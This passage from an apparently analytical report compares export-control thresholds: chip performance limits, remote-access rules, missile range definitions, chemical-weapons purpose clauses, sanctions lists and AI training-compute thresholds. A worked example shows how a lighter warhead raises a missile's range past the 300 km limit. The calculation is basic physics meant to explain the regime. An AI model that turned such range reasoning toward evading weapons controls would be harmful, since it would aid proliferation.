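A second category, in which exporters could sometimes notify the government instead of obtaining a licence, started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that a companion rule extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

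### One chip above the limits and one below

Nvidia then made the H20 for China. The table compares it with the A100. The A100 figures come from Nvidia, and those for the H20 come from its reported specifications and the published area of the larger chip from which Nvidia derived it.

| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
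| Silicon area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |
| Data read from memory each second | About 2 terabytes | About 4 terabytes |
| Under the 2023 limits | Controlled | Not controlled |

The H20's TPP was 32 points short of 2,400, the threshold for the second category, which cannot have been a coincidence. But the limit left buyers with a much weaker chip, with only about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the H100, the model Nvidia was selling elsewhere.

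A chip running a trained language model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 could read data from memory twice as fast as the controlled A100, which made it well suited to running models even though it was poor at training them. GAO had criticised MTOPS in 2000 for leaving out memory speed, and the chip limits left it out too. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

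### Selling chips above the line

The threshold that determines which exports need a licence is separate from the policy for reviewing licence applications. In 2026 the United States loosened its review policy but did not change the threshold. According to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200 and similar chips to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials consider applications to export these chips case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

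The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of roughly 15,800. This is more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. The rule has its own upper limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. AMD's MI325X, which the hardware vendor Introl lists beside the H200 in *BIS Export Policy Shift*, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the rule's limit. Officials seem to have set that limit to fit products that companies already wanted to sell.

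Applicants must also meet conditions unrelated to speed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* mentions that they must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have an outside laboratory test the chips there, and check customers and their remote access. A 25 percent tariff would presumably apply to chips made abroad when they enter the country for testing.

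For a time, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could buy chips that its parent could not. The uncertainty arose after the US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide chip rule from January of that year. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported doubts over whether some subsidiaries had acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that the licence requirement had applied since November 2023 to any company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever its offices were. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity.

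### Renting the chips instead

A rule that covered only deliveries would not apply to a Chinese company that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. The UN's 1986 wording left the same gap for mainframes. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for artificial intelligence, says the rule aims to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

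Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That equals about 760 H200s or, by Nvidia's specifications, about 330 of the newer B200s.

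Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, and a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take more than two years. A customer just under the limit could therefore fine-tune models and run them for many users, but could not quickly train a very large one.

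This threshold applies to whole clusters, adding up the performance of their chips instead of rating each one. It also combines "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a unified whole, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. It might avoid it by renting from several unconnected operators, each below the limit, but it would find it hard to train a single model that way without linking the sites.

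The rest of the rule depends on who the customers are and what they do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. A data centre's owner may therefore have to find out whether a Chinese customer is ranking videos or training a language model on the same chips. The owner also needs a licence if the customer base later becomes largely Chinese, since the rule covers changes of use after delivery.

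Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

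Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deals "significant but contestable". It advises companies with several sites to assess whether officials might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Operators can so redesign their networks to stay under the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips.

### When a proxy becomes the legal line

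Governments care about what a computer helps a buyer do, but they can't read that off a data sheet, so they regulate speed as a proxy. Before speed has legal consequences, it tends to rise with usefulness because manufacturers improve everything at once. A legal limit gives them a reason to hold down the measured quantity and improve the others. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300. After the 2023 rule set a threshold of 4,800, the company made a version for China that scored about 4,700 to stay below it.

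In *H200*, Lewis argues that this history should discourage chip controls altogether. Lewis says buyers got around the MTOPS limit by combining slower chips, officials had to keep updating it, and the restrictions encouraged China to build its own industry. The first two points fit the record of the 1990s well. The third is harder to establish, because China had other reasons to want a chip industry. A proxy can also still be useful after companies design around it. If the measured quantity is itself valuable, as arithmetic performance is for training, a product kept just below the limit is worse than one above it.

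The repairs make the control more complicated. Since 2022 American officials have added criteria for density, memory speed, the total for a data centre, the location of the parent company and the customer's use. Each addition closed a gap but gave exporters more to find out, sometimes from customers who may not want to tell them. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP in a minute but may need months to trace the owner of a company renting servers in Malaysia.

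Thresholds are still workable for chips because a buyer can do little to raise the rating of any one chip. A buyer can connect a thousand H20s, but an inspector who examines them years later will find that each has much the same TPP as when it was sold.

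## Definitions that cover unlisted and convertible goods

A buyer can change a missile much more than a chip, since a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a missile suppliers' group formed in 1987, therefore bases its main limit on what a missile could do, regardless of the range the seller advertises. Its 35 members now include South Africa.

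The members' control list, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), covers any complete rocket that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A parallel entry for cruise missiles and drones uses the same figures. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) traces the 300 km figure to the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, and the 500 kg figure to intelligence agencies' belief that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much.

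### A missile with a lighter warhead

Under the Annex, range means the farthest a missile could fly with full tanks, on the best trajectory and without wind. Operating restrictions don't count, so a manufacturer cannot escape the limit by programming a missile to stop short. Governments must also consider how much range a buyer could gain by reducing the payload.

A hypothetical missile has 2,000 kg of fuel, 1,000 kg of structure and an 800 kg warhead, and its exhaust leaves the engine at 2,220 metres a second. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, its final speed is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its launch mass to its mass without fuel. With the full warhead, that is 2,220 × ln(3,800 ÷ 1,800), or about 1,659 metres a second. Over short distances, the maximum range is roughly the square of that speed divided by the acceleration due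 to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), or about 280 km.

| Warhead | Launch mass | Mass without fuel | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,659 m/s | 280 km |
| 700 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,700 kg | 1,727 m/s | 304 km |
| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,881 m/s | 361 km |

The missile's range as sold is 20 km below the limit. With a 500 kg warhead, its range exceeds the limit by 61 km without any change to the engine or fuel tanks. The regime therefore controls the missile from the start.

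China and the United States had this argument over China's M-11 missile, which reportedly had a range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China maintained that this was below the 300 km limit. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. It imposed sanctions in August 1993 because China had sold M-11 components to Pakistan, and agreed to lift them in October 1994, when China accepted that a missile's "inherent capabilities" determine whether the guidelines apply. But Wolfsthal pointed out at the time that Chinese officials had never admitted that this principle covered the M-11.

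The argument for judging a missile by its potential is that fitting a smaller warhead takes far less skill than building a missile. A limit on the product as sold would have stopped only buyers who could not fit a smaller warhead themselves. The Annex supports this approach by defining "capable of" broadly. An item qualifies if it is suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured it for that purpose. The Annex defines "specially designed" much more narrowly, so an item counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other use.

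Definitions based on capability can also cover goods meant for civilian use. The US government's handbook on the Annex, MTCR (2017), gives the example of a rocket sold to put small satellites into orbit, which might also carry more than 500 kg over 300 km. Members are supposed to presume that they will refuse such exports "regardless of their purpose", although the guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes. The regime also controls missiles that can reach 300 km only with lighter loads, but less strictly. FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, an older version of the handbook's text, explains that the regime covers these missiles because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones.

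SIPRI (2022) notes that the wording still covers newer hypersonic missiles that can carry the payload far enough. But it leaves out piloted aircraft, even those that can carry a heavier bomb much farther than a Scud. Wolfsthal called it a double standard for the United States to sell such aircraft while criticising China's missile exports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) also stresses that the guidelines are voluntary. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive items, even if they exceeded the main limit.

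Engineers can calculate a rocket's potential from its mass and fuel. A drone's potential is harder to judge, and no such formula exists for an AI model, so testers have to try the model to find out what it can do. The regime also tries to control what happens after delivery. If a listed item could contribute to a system for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the recipient's government must promise that, without the supplier's consent, nobody will modify or copy the item or pass on replicas or derivatives of it.

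### Chemicals judged by their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. A test based on potential would work poorly for poisons, because many useful chemicals can kill. Under Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

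The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes. This gives inspectors something to measure, which a test of intention alone would not.

The Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. These lists don't define what the Convention bans. Chlorine is on none of them, and water companies use it in bulk, but a government that fills bombs with it has made a chemical weapon. The embargo on South Africa didn't separate lists from the scope of the ban in this way, so whenever governments argued over a list, they were also arguing over how far the ban went.

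### What the purpose clause covered before the list did

The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, show the difference. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, although published accounts had described these agents long before then. On 4 March 2018, someone used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. In June, the same chemical poisoned two more people in the area, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died.

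Britain could treat the Salisbury attack as a use of chemical weapons before member states added the agents to the schedules. Nine days after the attack, it told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated. Russia rejected the accusation. Listing the agents took more than two years. Member states adopted the change on 27 November 2019 and it came into force on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

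The drafters tried hard to write entries that would last. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of molecules instead of individual substances. Kelle puts the number of possible members at about 300 billion, even on a restricted count. Russia objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic, and that two families might still not be enough. It proposed five more groups, dropped one that the Council would not accept, and joined a consensus on the rest.

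On 20 August 2020, less than 11 weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW reported that the poison was another unscheduled chemical. It combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither, so it was not on the list, even though the list covered billions of chemicals. It was still a chemical weapon under the purpose clause.

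Classifying a substance as a chemical weapon does not identify who used it or compel that party to answer. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. Member states could also have demanded a challenge inspection, which the accused state may not refuse, but they had not done so when Kelle wrote in 2022. Kelle also asks how officials can know whether a chemical is scheduled or meant as a weapon, and warns that comparing molecules with the schedules is likely to be impractical for non-chemists.

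Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body, and accused Russia of breaching the Convention. Russia denied the charge and argued that the Convention does not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

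The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) answered Russia's argument by citing Article II, which covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and by noting that saxitoxin, a natural toxin like epibatidine, is on the schedules. The American reading is plainly better, but Russia could hardly have made this argument if epibatidine had been scheduled too.

### Iraq: a long list with deadlines

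In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with the country. An exemption called the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on approved civilian goods. A committee of Council members reviewed the contracts, and any member could delay one indefinitely. In May 2002 Syria's representative complained about the committee's handling of contracts worth more than $5 billion.

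That month the Council adopted Resolution 1409, which replaced this system with the Goods Review List. MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* gives the list's length as 332 pages, whereas the Council's 1986 list for South Africa fitted into one sentence. Military goods remained banned outright. Items on the new list needed the committee's approval, while unlisted civilian items could go ahead.

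The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) reproduces the procedure:

1. UN staff had 10 working days to register an application.
2. Weapons inspectors and nuclear experts then had 10 working days to check it against the list. If they did nothing, the sale was approved.
3. If they found a listed item, the exporter's government had 10 working days to ask them to reconsider.
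4. The committee then had 10 working days to approve the item, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for more information. If it did nothing, the sale was approved.

An application with no listed items could therefore be processed in 20 working days, and one with a listed item in 40, though requests for information could add months. The rest of a contract no longer had to wait for a disputed item, so a hospital could receive its beds while the committee debated its computers. A government could still object, but it now had to act to stop a sale.

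In December 2002 the Council voted 13 to 0 to add more items to the Iraqi list at the United States' request, according to the Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*. The resolution, the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1454 (2002)* (2002), also provided for regular reviews to add or delete entries. The Iraqi list had changed within eight months, whereas South Africa's embargo had produced one list in 17 years. It became largely irrelevant in May 2003, when the Council lifted the civilian trade sanctions on Iraq after the American-led invasion.

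A list can screen only the contracts that somebody submits. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of inspectors, reported that Iraq had bought missile engines from Poland through intermediaries. Such engines were banned under any definition, and the sellers had no reason to submit the contracts to the UN, so a more precise list would not have prevented the sales. Nor would it have prevented the roughly $1.8 billion in illegal payments that Iraq collected from companies in the programme, according to a 2005 finding by a UN-appointed inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank.

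### North Korea: from lists to whole customs chapters

The Council moved in the opposite direction on North Korea, from a narrow control to a very wide one. In 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, Resolution 1718 banned major weapons and adopted existing lists of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items. Using existing lists meant that the Council did not have to write its own, and exporters in many countries already knew the entries.

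North Korea could still buy useful goods that were not on the control lists. In 2011 it imported heavy off-road trucks from China, and its forestry ministry certified that they would carry timber. In April 2012 the army drove them through Pyongyang carrying long-range missiles. A UN panel of experts concluded that North Korea had probably broken its promise deliberately and converted the trucks. Later that year, South Korea recovered pieces of a North Korean rocket from the sea, and the panel found ordinary commercial parts from several countries among them.

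In March 2016 the Council adopted Resolution 2270, which added a binding catch-all clause requiring states to block any item, listed or not, if they determine that it could contribute to North Korea's nuclear, missile or other prohibited weapons programmes. A second clause covers anything except food and medicine that could directly contribute to developing the operational capabilities of its armed forces. A timber truck could fall under either clause. But each government makes its own determination, so one that chooses not to investigate can still allow the export, as some governments did with South Africa.

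In December 2017, after North Korea tested a missile that might reach the whole United States, the Council went further and banned all industrial machinery, transport vehicles, iron, steel and other metals in Resolution 2397, which defined them by chapters of the international customs code. A customs officer can apply such a ban by reading the code on the declaration, without judging the buyer's intentions. The ban also stops farm pumps and sewing machines, and aid organisations have had to apply for exemptions even for simple equipment.

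The Council could allow a long list of exceptions for Iraq because UN staff reviewed contracts and controlled the money. It had no such control over North Korea's trade. The expert panel that investigated violations closed in April 2024 because Russia had vetoed its renewal in March.

### Catch-all clauses in national law

The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) contain a short model catch-all clause, which the MTCR handbook reproduces. Governments must require authorisation to export an unlisted item if they have informed the exporter that it may be intended for a system that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who is aware that an item is intended for such a system must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation.

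The EU's catch-all clause has the same two triggers. The current regulation, from 2021, also lets member states require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion.

The EU's definition of "military end use", its test for unlisted exports to countries under an arms embargo, is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers the following:

- building an item into military equipment that is on a national munitions list
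- using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, make or maintain such equipment
- using unfinished products in a plant that makes it

Applied to apartheid South Africa, this rule would have covered a lathe for a shell factory and probably a computer that ran the production line. It would not have covered the computers for police files or an ordinary lorry for carrying soldiers, because neither is part of a weapon or equipment for making one. Britain's enhanced control applies to nearly anything for an embargoed country's army or police, so it would cover both once the government had informed the exporter.

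The United States introduced its catch-all rules in the early 1990s, after it emerged that Iraq's weapons programmes contained a good deal of Western equipment. An exporter needs a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if it knows they will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. Separate rules cover military use and military users in particular countries. The rules for China, as rewritten in 2020, applied only to a list of less sensitive goods, including some electronics and computers. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the rules for Russia have applied to almost everything the regulations cover.

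American law defines knowledge to include an awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them. In their guidance, they list warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers, and tell exporters not to "self-blind". Under this definition, a company that sold computers to South Africa's central purchasing board without asking which department wanted them would have taken a risk.

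### Can anyone police what an exporter knows?

Critics object that these clauses depend on what the exporter knows. A customs officer can't detect a violation by inspecting a crate of unlisted pumps, and a prosecutor must later prove what a sales manager knew. Careful companies pay to check their customers, while careless ones accept orders without checking. A buyer who lies well can deceive both. In the case of the forestry trucks, the Chinese seller had a certificate from a government ministry, so a rule based on the seller's knowledge would have covered the sale only if the seller had doubted the certificate.

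This is a good reason not to rely on a catch-all clause alone, but a weaker reason to do without one, because the government can also act on its own knowledge. If an intelligence service learns that a shipment of pumps is going to a missile plant, officials can tell the exporter, who then cannot plead ignorance. Without the clause, officials might have no legal power to stop an unlisted item, even if they knew how it would be used.

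Lists also depend on exporters, because companies classify their own products. But an outsider can test a pump against a specification years later, while enforcing a catch-all clause requires evidence of what someone knew, which may be only a few emails. Catch-all clauses will therefore probably stop fewer shipments than their wording covers, and work best against buyers whom officials are already watching.

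Catch-all clauses also apply only at the time of sale. An exporter who honestly sells a truck to a forestry company has complied, even if the army takes the truck a year later and mounts a launcher on it. Under the missile regime, governments address this problem by judging a rocket's potential before the sale and asking for a promise not to modify it. Catch-all clauses have no equivalent for a truck that nobody suspected, so once the conversion is discovered, the seller's government can only refuse further orders.

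## Control lists and training-compute thresholds for AI models

The control lists that most supplier states share have no entry for general-purpose AI models. A list can still cover a model as software or as technology, but coverage usually depends on how the model relates to another item on the list.

The lists cover a program only if an entry describes it directly or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They cover technology only if it is "required" for such an item. The Wassenaar Arrangement counts blueprints, formulae and models as technology, and SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann thinks this could conceivably include algorithms, training data and finished AI models. But Wassenaar limits "required" to the information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance.

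### A missile seeker and a chatbot

Suppose a company is building a missile seeker, the part that finds the target, and the seeker is on a control list. The company trains the seeker's model with a learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. Hospitals use the same algorithm to find tumours, and inventors usually publish such algorithms. Brockmann judges that an algorithm like this would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model was controlled.

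Training data is a closer case. A million unsorted photographs are of little use in developing a missile. The collection has a clear military purpose once somebody has picked out and labelled the armoured vehicles and added copies showing them as they would appear from a diving missile. Many arms makers prepare such data themselves or commission it, and Brockmann notes that this makes it easier to tell whether the data is "required" or the resulting software "specially designed". The weights trained on it would be the easiest of the three to classify.

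Suppose one of the company's engineers uses a general-purpose model to write some of the seeker's code. The model meets neither test. It is not peculiarly responsible for the seeker's performance, because it would help just as much with a parking sensor, and nobody designed it for missiles.

Fine-tuning can bring a general model within the lists because of the words "or modified". If the company trains the general model further on its seeker images, the new weights may count as software modified for a listed item. The control then covers the fine-tuned model but not the original. This is sensible when the fine-tuner openly works for an arms maker, but the control is harder to apply when the purpose is unclear. A model fine-tuned to count lorries for an insurance company may count military lorries equally well, and the file does not show which use its maker intended.

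Brockmann proposes that governments publish their interpretations of the two tests and add entries for particular sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. The United States had tried a narrow entry of this kind in 2020.

### An entry for imagery software

The entry appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which took effect on 6 January. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of image-recognition model, to analyse satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, but only if the software did all of the following:

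- It had a graphical interface in which users could mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
- It adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on them.
- It used the trained network to find the objects in new images by matching their rotational patterns.

An exporter could quickly check a product against this description, and could also easily design around it. WSGR, an American law firm, advised that software lacking any one of the four features probably fell outside the entry, but that separate programs that together supplied all four might fall inside it. A company could have replaced the graphical interface with typed commands, or used a different type of network. In October 2020, nine months after the entry took effect, Google researchers published the vision transformer, which recognises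 images without a convolutional network.

The entry controlled a tool for making models, so it would not have covered a finished network exported by itself, without the interface and the training function. Squire Patton Boggs (2020), another law firm, pointed out that the entry also left out the technology for developing the software. The entry therefore required a licence to export the program but not to explain to a foreign partner how to write one.

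The United States had put the software in a temporary class for items not yet on the main list. Such a control lasts one year, and officials can extend it twice if they have proposed it to the relevant group of supplier states. They submitted their proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time, but the pandemic kept the group from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. After that, only a published decision by the under secretary in charge could have extended it further.

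As of June 2026, the amendment history of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* contained no such decision. The table still lists the entry, but with an end date of 6 January 2023. It also lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so being listed does not show that a control is in force. The imagery control apparently lapsed after three years, and the software became an unlisted item that usually needs no licence.

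*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes American controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche products whose weights are not public. Cremean thinks agencies have held back from broader software controls because they would mostly be ineffective.

### Six operations per parameter per token

To apply a training-compute threshold, a developer only has to count the arithmetic operations used in training, and a simple formula gives a good estimate. The rule can leave out what the model is for and how it is built.

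A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tiny piece of a network with three inputs and two outputs has 3 × 2 = 6 weights, also called parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 12 in all. It then works backwards from the error in the answer. This takes twice as many operations, because for each weight the computer does one calculation to pass the error back to the previous layer and another to find out how to change the weight. The total is 12 + 24 = 36 operations, or six per weight.

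For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the estimate is therefore 6 × N × D. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta reported the same figure. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the right estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

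An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much toward training compute as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas the measure that American officials use for chips takes the length of the numbers into account. The training-compute total also doesn't depend on which chips did the work or how long they took.

### From a duty to report to an export licence

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order did not specify whether later fine-tuning counted towards them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

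A week earlier, the same figure of 10²⁶ had entered export law through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries were exempt if they met security conditions, and officials would normally refuse applications for anyone else.

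BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It cited research showing that performance improves with compute when the design stays the same, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10²⁶ partly because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, so controlling those would have come too late. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at about 10²⁶, would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

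The entry applied only to weights that the developer had kept private. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, and would probably have been refused, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. BIS defended the exemption by arguing that no known open-weight model had yet reached 10²⁶ training operations and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from open models. The entry also did not restrict customers abroad who only sent questions to a model over the internet.

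### What counted as training

The drafters evidently considered how a developer might stay below the limit. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, so a company that had trained a private model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10²⁴ would have exceeded the limit, with a total of 1.01 × 10²⁶. Any version fine-tuned from a model already above the limit was also above it, because the original training still counted.

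The rules also covered models trained on the output of other models. In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model write millions of answers and trains a small model to imitate them. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eightieth of the limit. If a single private teacher had written more than a tenth of the material, however, the developer also had to count the operations used to write it and to train the teacher. The small model would then have been controlled if its teacher had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A teacher that had written only 9 percent of the material would have added nothing to the count. For a teacher above the one-tenth threshold whose weights were public, the developer had to add only the operations used to write the material.

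A model made by further training published weights, and then kept private, was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a larger total, whichever was higher. The first figure, a quarter of the main threshold, comes from the control entry itself. The explanatory text at the front of the rule gives it as 2 × 10²⁵.

The threshold could also rise as published models improved. A private model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than anyone would need to match the most capable published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the exemption should not shrink when training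 methods became more efficient. The exemption applied regardless of who published the model, so a release by a Chinese company would have loosened the American control as much as one by Meta.

That reasoning works for general ability, which the rule measured by average score on widely used tests, but less well for a particular danger. A private model could have a lower average score than the best open model and still contain more information about pathogens.

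### The end of entry 4E091

Exporters did not have to comply with the new requirements until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, so the control on weights never operated.

Formally rescinding the rule has taken much longer. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had earlier described the project as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and replacing them with a more streamlined framework. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the press release announcing that the rule would not be enforced was itself a rule, which the department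 should have submitted to Congress.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS has formally repealed the rule. The repeal seems to be part of the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, because Gayed describes an exemption for American companies in five countries that also appears in that rule. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists new licence requirements for chips and data centres but none for model weights. Repealing the whole framework would remove entry 4E091, which would leave the United States with no compute threshold for exporting weights.

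### The European and Californian thresholds

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are part of safety laws, which apply to developers whether or not they export anything. Like export controls, these laws have to define which models are covered and when a changed model counts as a new one.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data before release. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission and take on additional safety duties, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other criteria, and it can change the threshold without new legislation, for example if training becomes more efficient.

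The Act puts these duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification, so it doesn't have to document the original training.

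If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original was in the high-impact class. For a very large model, this is much stricter than a third of the actual training compute, so modifiers have a reason to find out how much was used.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications". Unlike the EU guidelines, the law sets no minimum size for a modification, so even an hour of fine-tuning adds to the total.

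The duties in SB 53, however, fall on a "frontier developer", whose definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Read naturally, this means the person's own computing. On that reading, a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

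### One modified model under three rules

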